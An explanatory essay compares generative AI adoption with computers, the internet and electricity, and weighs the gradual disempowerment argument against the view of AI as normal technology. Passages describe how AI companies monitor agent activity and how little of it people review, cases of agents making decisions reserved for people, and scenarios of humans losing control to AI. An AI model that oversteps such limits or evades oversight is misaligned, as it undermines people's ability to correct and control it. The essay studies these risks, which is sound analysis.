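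AI use for any purpose, at work or at home, can also be compared with internet use. The last row uses the journal version's figure for late 2024 and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figure for May 2026. The rates assume a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Technology | Early reading | Later reading | r per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years | 0.1 |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years | 0.4 |
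| Generative AI | 45% after 2 years | 62% after 3.5 years | 0.5 |

AI adoption is far ahead of internet adoption at the same age, but its curve is only a little steeper. Most of the lead dates from the first two years, as one would expect if AI spread quickly because people already owned what they needed to use it. ChatGPT was free and opened in a browser, whereas new internet users had to buy a modem and a subscription, and new computer users had to buy a computer.

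Comparing home and work use also tests this explanation. If low cost was AI's main advantage, its lead over the PC should have been largest at home, where people paid for the computer themselves. That was the case in 2024, when about 34 percent of people used AI outside work, compared with 5 percent who used a computer at home in 1984. The figures for work were almost level. AI's lead at work in 2026 is harder to attribute to household costs, though employers had to pay for computers too.

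The comparison also counts very different amounts of use as equal. A typist who spent all day at a computer in 1984 and a manager who asks a chatbot for one email would both answer yes to "Do you use it for your job?" In 2024, a fifth of the people who used AI at work spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it. Only 12 percent of workers used AI daily in November 2025. If more than half of the computer users of 1984 used theirs every day, daily use was more common for the PC than for AI at about the same age.

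Other choices, such as the start date and the unit counted, can also change the ranking. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, so counting from then would make the PC look slower. Firms used machine learning long before ChatGPT, so counting all AI from 2022 makes it look faster than it was. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that historical data often give the share of households with a technology, while AI surveys count individuals. This makes AI look slower by comparison, because one telephone counted for a whole family and a ChatGPT account counts for only one person.

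Electricity took decades to change factories. According to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share reached about half roughly two decades later. These figures measure how much of the factories' power came from electric motors, so the closest equivalent for AI is the 6.3 percent of work hours that involved generative AI in the spring of 2026, not the 25 percent of firms that use AI at all. AI is still well ahead on that measure, but a person working with a chatbot for an hour may do most of the work, while an electric motor replaced the steam engine's power entirely.

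Mansfield's twelve industrial innovations are a better yardstick for adoption by firms. They took 7.8 years on average to reach half of the larger firms in their industries. In Willison's chart of BTOS data, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 to 40.7 percent in eight months. If adoption followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, half of these firms would use AI by the spring of 2027, about four and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Judged by how many large firms use it, AI would then be spreading faster than Mansfield's average but well within his range of 0.9 to 15 years, even though a chatbot needs none of the heavy equipment that most of his innovations required.

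### The missing count of decisions

To measure how fast delegation is spreading, researchers would need a representative count of decisions made without human review. For any one kind of decision, the rate would be:

delegation rate = decisions that took effect without a person's approval / all decisions of that kind

Nobody publishes such a count for the economy. Anthropic's study of who makes the decisions in coding sessions comes close, but it covers one product and only sessions with a person present. Anthropic also let outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR study its records, and each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. This makes the results more independent but no more representative, because the records still cover only Claude's users.

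The most detailed evidence on delegation within organizations comes from the companies that develop AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates doing research work from reviewing it and from deciding what to do. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, AI did at least large parts of the task in more than 90 percent of the company's AI research and development. The share of work that AI "led", meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request, rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Even the 26 percent is not a delegation rate, because people still supervised that work and approved the results.

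Any count must also specify what qualifies as review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity at Anthropic and OpenAI. That figure covers dedicated safety reviews, mostly of activity that automatic monitors have flagged. It omits engineers' checks of their own agents' work, so it doesn't mean that the companies delegate the other 99.99 percent. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

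People can also approve work without checking it, as when a clerk approves 1,000 orders without reading them. Pistillo and colleagues propose to test for this by planting deliberate flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies list the decisions that only people may make, and report every case in which an agent made one anyway. AI companies currently choose which figures to disclose, and most of these figures measure the quantity of work, such as the share of code that AI writes.

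For ordinary firms, a survey question would be the most practical start. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) contains one about the share of a firm's recurring decisions that AI recommends or makes. Its answer options combine the number of decisions with the degree of human control. They include "10–30% AI recommended; human approval required" and, at the top, more than 55 percent fully automated. A firm that has fully automated 5 percent of its decisions has no accurate option, although it delegates more than a firm where people approve every recommendation.

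Asking about one kind of decision at a time would work better. The Census Bureau could ask how many of a firm's last 100 purchase orders or refunds took effect without anyone's approval, and whether AI or a fixed rule made the choice. The second question is necessary because shops reordered stock automatically long before ChatGPT. About 20,000 firms answer each BTOS survey and a quarter of them use AI, so about 5,000 firms that use AI would respond. That is enough to detect a practice even if only one in 20 of them had adopted it. However, the person filling in the form would have to look up the answer.

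The Bureau would also need to ask how much money was involved. Calder's agent places 900 of 1,000 orders without approval, a delegation rate of 90 percent. If those orders average $200 and the 100 that a clerk approves average $5,000, the agent controls only 26 percent of the spending. That share is the better guide to how much a faulty agent could cost Calder in a month, while the delegation rate better indicates how much work its clerks would have to take back if the firm switched the agent off.

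## The argument that adoption itself erodes human control

A count of unreviewed decisions would be especially useful for testing the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AI, each for sensible reasons, until institutions no longer need people and stop serving them. They later published a version at a leading machine learning conference, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) introduced the idea to a general audience.

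### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, states and cultures today give people much of what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on people's work, money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, but easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

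In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. Culture has a similar limit, since beliefs that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it.

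The best evidence that dependence matters comes from rentier states, which get more of their revenue from oil or other resources than from taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a related argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, the "intelligence curse". They suggest that owners of capital could one day produce wealth by renting AI workers, much as a state pumps oil, without needing anyone's labour. But oil wealth doesn't always make states less accountable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

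### From unneeded to powerless

Kulveit and colleagues then argue that AI could take over most of what people contribute. Income would go to the owners of AI instead of to workers, who would have less to spend and little to gain from a strike. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say, and with automated surveillance and weapons it would need fewer police and soldiers, who might disobey orders. AI could also produce much of what people read and watch, so harmful ideas could spread even while the communities that held them declined.

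The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The weakest step in the argument is from people being unneeded to people being permanently powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. A city can depend completely on its water company while residents still elect the council that regulates the company. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

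### A firm that stops checking

People could avoid this by keeping the important decisions for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues doubt people will, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that don't.

Suppose Calder Fittings drafts its price quotes with AI and pays staff $5,000 a month to check them. It wins 300 orders a month and makes $100 on each. Without checks, 3 percent of orders would contain a mistake that costs $1,000. But checking delays quotes, and customers like quick answers, so Calder would gain 100 orders a month if it alone stopped checking and lose 100 if only its rivals stopped.

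| Calder's monthly profit | Rivals check their quotes | Rivals stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| Calder checks its quotes | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Calder stops checking | $28,000 | $21,000 |

Calder earns more without checks whatever its rivals do. If its rivals face the same figures, every firm stops checking and earns $21,000 instead of the $25,000 it would have earned if all of them had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies it to people who use AI without verifying the output, which can suit each user but lowers the standard of knowledge that everyone relies on. In Hila's analysis, communication and institutional norms can prevent this. In Calder's industry, an enforced rule that a person must check every quote would restore each firm's earnings to $25,000.

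The result depends on how much mistakes cost. If each bad quote cost $2,000, Calder would earn more by keeping its checkers, whatever its rivals did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes, from work by Athey and colleagues, that a firm may do best to leave decisions with people, even when AI predicts better, if this gives them a reason to gather information the firm needs. Competition therefore favours delegation most where mistakes cost little or where someone other than the firm pays for them.

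Better AI could strengthen the pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite a finding by Bastani and Cachon that as AI becomes more reliable, getting people to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive. A clerk who finds one mistake in 10,000 quotes will probably stop reading closely. David Krueger, a co-author of the disempowerment paper, argues in *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that AI could be so capable that competition compels firms to use it even if they don't trust it.

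*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants played competing firms. Some could hand pricing to an algorithm for a whole round of the game, while others received recommendations they could override. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm. Keeping a person in charge may therefore speed up adoption, at least at first. The experiment cannot show whether people would still use their override after years of good results.

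### A model of excessive automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas have the most developed formal model of the competitive pressure, though it concerns jobs instead of control. In the model, each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Automation saves wages, but the workers it displaces buy less, and that loss falls on every firm in the sector. The share each firm chooses, and the share that would be best for all the firms together, are:

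firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

best joint choice = (s − ℓ) / k

Here s is the saving per automated task, ℓ is the spending the sector loses per displaced worker, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly further tasks get harder to automate. Each firm takes into account only its own share of the lost spending, ℓ/N, so it automates too much.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 percent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income. Then s is 0.70 of a wage and ℓ is 0.35 (0.5 × 0.7). If k equals one wage, a monopolist automates 35 percent of its tasks, while two competitors each automate 52.5 percent and ten competitors each automate 66.5 percent. As the number of firms grows, the share approaches 70 percent, twice the share that would be best for the firms jointly.

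Each firm gains by automating, even though it can see that mass automation will shrink its market. Under these assumptions, almost a third of tasks stay with people, but firms would automate every task if the saving were large enough compared with k. For example, even two competitors would do so if k were half a wage instead of a whole one. The basic model also keeps wages and output fixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that flexible wages and more productive AI do not remove the problem, but the size of the effect in a real economy is unknown.

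### How losses spread

One institution might protect people when another fails them. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their income while it relied less on their taxes, which would give it more leverage over them.

Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If this won them looser rules and public approval, they could replace more people and have still more to spend.

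This part of the argument explains how a problem in the labour market could become a loss of political control. It is also the hardest part to test, because the same links can work in people's favour. For example, voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that restrains AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues show that the links don't automatically protect people, but they don't show that the links will usually do harm.

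### Where adoption enters

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual disempowerment as a series of steps, in which widespread use of AI comes after the capability and before the displacement of workers. Adoption is therefore necessary for gradual disempowerment but not sufficient. The steps require different things from adoption, and its speed matters more for some than for others.

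| Step in the argument | What it requires | Does it depend on speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Nothing; it describes the present | No |
| AI can do what people now contribute | Capable AI, whether or not firms use it | No |
| Competition pushes firms to drop human review | Rivals that already delegate | Yes, because pressure builds as more rivals delegate |
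| Institutions that need people less serve them less | Replacement of people in much of the economy and government | Partly, because other safeguards take time to build |
| Losses in one system weaken the others | Replacement in several systems at once | Yes, because a slower system could still restrain a faster one |
| The loss becomes permanent | No realistic way to take the work back | Partly, because skills and staff disappear over time |

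From the fourth row on, the argument requires AI to replace people, and widespread occasional use does not show that this is happening. In the spring of 2026, about 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it was involved in only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If every worker used it as much as current users do, the share would be about 14 percent (6.3 / 0.45), and a person would still be working in each of those hours.

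Kulveit and colleagues propose more relevant measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. The second and third resemble the delegation rate, which nobody yet publishes. Their open research questions include how to tell helpful augmentation from harmful displacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that, even for military systems alone, the concept still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly.

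Wages would be a poor early warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Healthy wages today are therefore consistent with the hypothesis, which makes it harder to refute.

AI could also begin to replace people while they still hold their jobs, which a count of replaced workers would miss. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with AI, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their output reflects human values less and less, important work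 could drift away from what people want even though a person signs off on it.

### AI that serves its owners

Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the argument in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He doubts that owners would lose control of AI that reliably does what they want, since they could ask it whether their power was slipping and get a true answer. He also argues that a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, so they should be able to agree on limits. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in control. He guesses that all people losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

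Jan Kulveit had already answered part of this in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post from February 2025. He argues that the most capable AI will probably come from a large company or a government and will serve that institution instead of individual citizens. By then, he adds, weaker AI will also have changed the institution's incentives. His argument is convincing for ordinary people but less so for the heads of those institutions, who could presumably change the AI's instructions. The two sides therefore agree that most people could lose influence, and disagree mainly about whether those leaders would lose it too.

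Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since well-aligned AI might make better ones. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to make this disagreement precise for one person with an AI adviser:

disempowerment = value the person could attain alone − value the person can expect with the adviser

Both values are measured against the goals the person had at the start. Someone who could reach 100 alone and expects 80 with the adviser has lost 20, while someone who expects 120 has gained 20, even if the adviser in effect makes every choice. Davidson's view fits this measure. Kulveit and colleagues would still count a loss in the second case if people could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose themselves. Part of the dispute is therefore about values, which better data on adoption cannot settle.

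### Capital and votes

Davidson argues that if wages disappeared, all income would come from capital, which people own and AI could invest for them. He concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership is a weak defence during rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Since those entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that today's owners could fall behind, but not that AI systems would replace them as owners.

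Many of the people Kulveit has debated expect democratic institutions to protect citizens. His paper argues that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that voters could no longer understand. That argument somewhat underrates the vote, since governments already court pensioners' votes without needing their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked.

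### Taxes and regulation

Davidson thinks governments could easily tax AI's earnings at more than 50 percent and regulate the few companies that matter. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also supports taxing AI, but it accepts the comparison with oil states and calls for governments to act before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Its proposal is better because it relies on governments while they still need voters' work and taxes.

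In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a universal basic income and taxes on capital income leave firms' incentive to automate unchanged, and only a tax on each automated task corrects it. Redistribution could therefore protect people's living standards while AI continued to replace workers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard such limits as stopgaps because countries that accepted them could fall behind those that did not.

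### Earlier automation

Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries without disempowering people as a whole. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build on, explain this by a "reinstatement effect", in which new tasks that need people appear as automation removes others. A century in which labour's share of income stayed stable supports this explanation.

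Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the thinking. AI could learn both the old tasks and the new ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite research by Autor and colleagues, who found that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work has not always kept pace. The historical record is therefore reassuring only as long as people can do some valuable work better or more cheaply than AI.

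### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, so in their account society drifts towards disaster almost unopposed. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. They form movements, demand laws and refuse to use products, and Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology itself does. Davidson similarly expects people to respond as a gradual problem becomes visible.

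The disempowerment paper discusses resistance mostly to explain why it would fail. Firms and countries that hold back would lose out to those that don't, and a state with advanced AI might stop protests before they grew. The second reason applies only once the state has such systems and no longer needs many people to run them. Before then, citizens can still strike, vote and refuse orders. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human control less likely, but a conflict over AI could also end with the side that delegates more to AI in charge.

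## The argument that slow adoption keeps people in control

People can resist a loss of influence only if they notice it in time, so it matters how quickly AI replaces them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They argue that people can stay in control throughout, largely with methods already used for other powerful technologies.

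Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. They reject the idea that a superintelligent AI would overcome every obstacle. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of their argument, which is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the software, so AI cannot remove those limits by improving its own design.

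### Four steps from a model to a changed firm

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic change into four steps. The second column below comes from Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, and the third applies the steps to Calder Fittings, the invented wholesaler.

| Step | Narayanan's example | At Calder | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | A new model gets better at planning purchases | Computing power and research ideas |
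| Product | An AI code editor | A software company builds an ordering agent | Making the software reliable in real use |
| Adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | Clerks learn which orders to leave to the agent | How fast people change their habits |
| Reorganization | Extreme personalization | Calder redesigns its purchasing department and supplier contracts | Agreement among many people, and sometimes new laws |

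Suppose the steps take one, two, five and twelve years. If faster AI research cut the first step, invention, to zero, the total would fall only from 20 years to 19. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor can expect rapid progress in AI models and slow change in the economy at the same time.

In practice the steps overlap, because developers learn from how people use their products. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because each round had to happen on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

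Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing a product's release with its use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day, which supports their argument. Use of the thinking models then rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a model automatically. This weakens their argument, because it shows that when the obstacle is habit, a supplier can sometimes remove it for everyone with one change to the product.

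### What slows adoption and reorganization

A new technology often pays off only after a firm has also spent money on things like training, new procedures or a different building, which economists call complementary investment. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first. The big gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring and training workers. Each industry had to find a good design by experiment.

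AI may be following the same pattern. Most of the firms using AI in the BTOS supplement had changed nothing else, like a factory owner who replaces a steam engine with a motor and leaves the rest of the factory alone. The American factories that adopted industrial AI before ChatGPT also became less productive at first.

Adapting AI to a particular job is one of these complementary costs. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates it for computer vision, software that interprets images. Automating a task saves money if:

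number of workers × pay per worker × share of their work that is the task > yearly cost of the system

Checking the quality of ingredients is about 6 percent of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 could save about $14,000 a year (5 × 48,000 × 0.06) by automating these checks with computer vision, far less than the system costs. If the system cost $140,000 a year, the bakery would need 49 bakers to break even. Across the American economy, only 23 percent of the pay for tasks computer vision could do went to tasks that were worth the cost of automating.

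The Brookings estimate rises to as much as 88 percent if suppliers build one system for a whole industry and spread its cost over many firms. General chatbots already work like this, but each firm still has to pay to connect AI to its own records and procedures.

Safety rules and legal liability also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to explain why organizations are slow to trust complex models with important decisions. But hospitals were already using the tool when its faults emerged, so the case also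 shows that organizations are not always cautious before adopting a tool.

Evidence from doctors fits the argument better. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point in a year. A doctor who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer could face a malpractice claim. Radiology has gone furthest in adopting AI, and Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models. Yet the clinic employs 55 percent more radiologists than it did when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that the profession would soon be obsolete.

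Firms also rely on tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down. A clerk at Calder may know that one supplier's "two-day delivery" takes a week in December. An agent can't learn this from documents, so someone has to teach it or let it make mistakes. OpenAI sends engineers to customers for this kind of work. At the tractor maker John Deere, they work with farmers on AI advice about pesticides. What the engineers learn at one company may not help much at the next, and privacy rules can stop them from sharing it.

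The last brake is the need to check AI's work. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write. AI drafts it in five minutes, but a person then needs 25 minutes to check it. Even if drafting became instant, the job would still take 25 minutes. Checking is a greater burden when only an expert can do it. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from the publisher of *Nature*, describes an AI system that wrote three scientific papers, one of which scored well enough in peer review for a conference to accept it. Kapoor considers peer review too unreliable a test, so to evaluate AI-written papers, his team recruited scientists who had already studied the same questions.

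Unlike the other brakes, the cost of checking is easy for a firm to avoid, because the firm can stop checking. In the earlier example of price quotes, stopping was the profitable choice for Calder whenever mistakes were cheap enough. The cost of checking therefore slows delegation only if customers, courts or regulators make firms pay for their errors.

### From slow adoption to human control

Slow adoption helps people stay in control partly by giving them time to learn from failures. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Self-driving cars have provided lessons over a longer period. Cruise expanded aggressively, then lost its licence and shut down. Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures,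 while Waymo, which was more careful, took the lead. Regulators and the public learned from these companies while self-driving cars were still rare.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition often pushes firms to cut corners, as it did in American steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants. They argue that regulation stopped this by making companies pay for their accidents. Regulation could fail, they add, if firms adopted AI so quickly that regulators acted too late, but in 2025 they knew of no such rapid adoption for tasks with serious consequences.

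Extra time is useful only if people can recognize a failure. A car crash has an obvious cause, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this contrast themselves and expect some uses of AI to resemble social media. Gradual disempowerment would be similarly hard to recognize, because no single event would mark when people lost influence. Slow adoption would then give people more years to act, but they would have no clear signal that they should.

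The other part of the argument is that work will shift towards supervising AI. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual, but many factory workers now monitor and adjust machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI precisely what to do and overseeing the result. They do not think a person should approve every action, because that wastes most of the benefit of automation. In practice, people then either approve everything without reading it or lose business to a less careful competitor.

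They agree with Kulveit and colleagues on this point but disagree about whether other controls can replace approval. Calder, for example, could restrict its ordering agent to known suppliers, freeze it when a day's spending exceeds twice the usual amount, and have a clerk audit 50 orders a month. These controls need no scientific breakthrough and would catch many expensive errors.

It is less clear that supervision would preserve people's bargaining power. If one clerk can oversee agents that do the work of ten, people still control Calder, but it depends on one clerk instead of ten. Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of dependence. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a version of the reinstatement effect, in which people move to new tasks that AI cannot yet do. But that is a forecast about the demand for labour, and slow adoption does not guarantee it.

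Their argument is also narrower than its title suggests. They leave out military AI. They expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power and weaken democracy if governments do little about it, but consider these dangers serious rather than likely to threaten humanity's existence. They explain in the 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept that AI will spread slowly and still doubt that people will control it.

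### The position in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organization called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will still limit the pace of social change more than the technology does.

Their treatment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI, has changed more. The 2025 essay gave it little space, and the guide that followed said external bottlenecks would remain even if it happened. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. In 2026 they put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on their agenda. They accept that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with easily verified answers, but see a "growing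 chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work.

Their main evidence is a test that Kapoor's team calls shadow evaluation. The team chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI system the same research questions. The system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments and wrote decent literature reviews, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, rarely backtracked when a method failed, and judged its own work too leniently. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6.

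Two papers are a small sample, and some experts told *Nature* that tighter controls around the model would have fixed part of the problem. But another test supports the same conclusion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's performance gain.

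AI does better on smaller pieces of research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). These results are decent evidence that people still direct AI research, but they cover particular models in a field that changes within months, so they are a poor guide to how long that will last.

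Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the barriers that slow adoption. They ask how drug testing could be made faster, and they object to resistance against self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Slowing change can give people time, they write, but existing institutions also need serious reform. This is in tension with the safety argument, which relies on some of the same delays to expose failures. Their answer is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. That could work, but only if governments build resilience before the barriers are removed.

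*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI similar to earlier technologies such as electricity in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, since they decline to predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. Their argument is therefore about the coming decades, while Kulveit and colleagues worry about a permanent outcome, so both could be right.

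### Software that fits itself to the job

Many critics accept that people and institutions were slow to adopt earlier technologies but doubt that AI requires them to change as much. *Lab vs. Life*, a generally sympathetic review, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas factories had to adapt to electric motors. An agent could read a firm's old emails, work out its procedures and write the software to connect itself to the stock system. That would make customization cheaper and might solve part of the problem of tacit knowledge.

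*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Lifland found slow restructuring plausible but thought it more likely that companies would soon have an AI "remote worker" that works far faster than a person. Firms already know how to give work to remote staff, and an AI worker could use the same email, documents and software, so hiring it might require hardly any reorganization.

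Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles are often outside the work itself. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, though everyone can see the harm in the delay. A better agent does not change who is liable for a crash or get several institutions to switch at once. This reply is strong for hospitals and airports but much weaker for a wholesaler, which needs nobody's permission to let software order pipe fittings.

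In the usage logs from 2026, use of OpenAI's Codex grew fastest among people who were not software developers, which suggests that agents need less preparation at the start. But Anthropic's customers often still had to reorganize jobs to get the most value from AI. So agents seem to shorten the adoption step, but there is little sign yet that they shorten reorganization.

A direct test would compare similar firms that install the same kind of agent a year apart, and count the hours of human work each firm needs before the agent runs without approval. If AI is becoming able to install itself, the later firms should need far fewer hours.

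### Firms built around AI

AI could spread without old firms reorganizing if new firms replace them. *Lab vs. Life* also raises this possibility, citing Uber, which grew by ignoring taxi laws that its competitors obeyed. Companies built around AI from the start, often called AI-native firms, have no old procedures to change.

Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) provides the best evidence on how AI-native firms differ from others. The economists studied startups from 2020 to 2024 that had been through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains new companies, and other American startups with venture capital. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* puts the first group at nearly 2,900 companies and the second at tens of thousands. The economists classified each firm as AI-native or not, then linked it to data on its workforce.

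| AI-native startups compared with others of the same industry and age | Difference |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Share of engineers | 13% higher |
| Share of entry-level workers | About 15% lower |
| Share of managers | About 15% lower |
| Levels of seniority | Half a level fewer |
| Valuation | Similar |

If a firm has 25 percent fewer employees and the same valuation, its value per employee is a third higher (1 / 0.75 = 1.33). But a valuation reflects what investors expect, and investors have been paying high prices for companies connected with AI. Teo (2026), in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, cautions that these firms have not yet proven durable or productive. Kim and Koning compare startups with other startups, so their results cannot show whether AI-native firms are taking business from older companies.

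Their explanation for the small teams may matter more for control. Besides using AI tools in existing work, many of these firms put AI into the product itself, so that customers buy finished work. *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* describes one of them, FazeShift, which handles accounts receivable, collecting what a company's customers owe. Its agents deal with each client's particular exceptions, for which a traditional supplier would employ a whole department.

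A firm like Calder could hire such a company just as it might hire an outside bookkeeper. Calder would then have delegated a whole function to AI, but a survey of the firm might miss the change entirely because its own staff would use no more AI than before. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that reorganization must be slow, because the customer doesn't have to reorganize.

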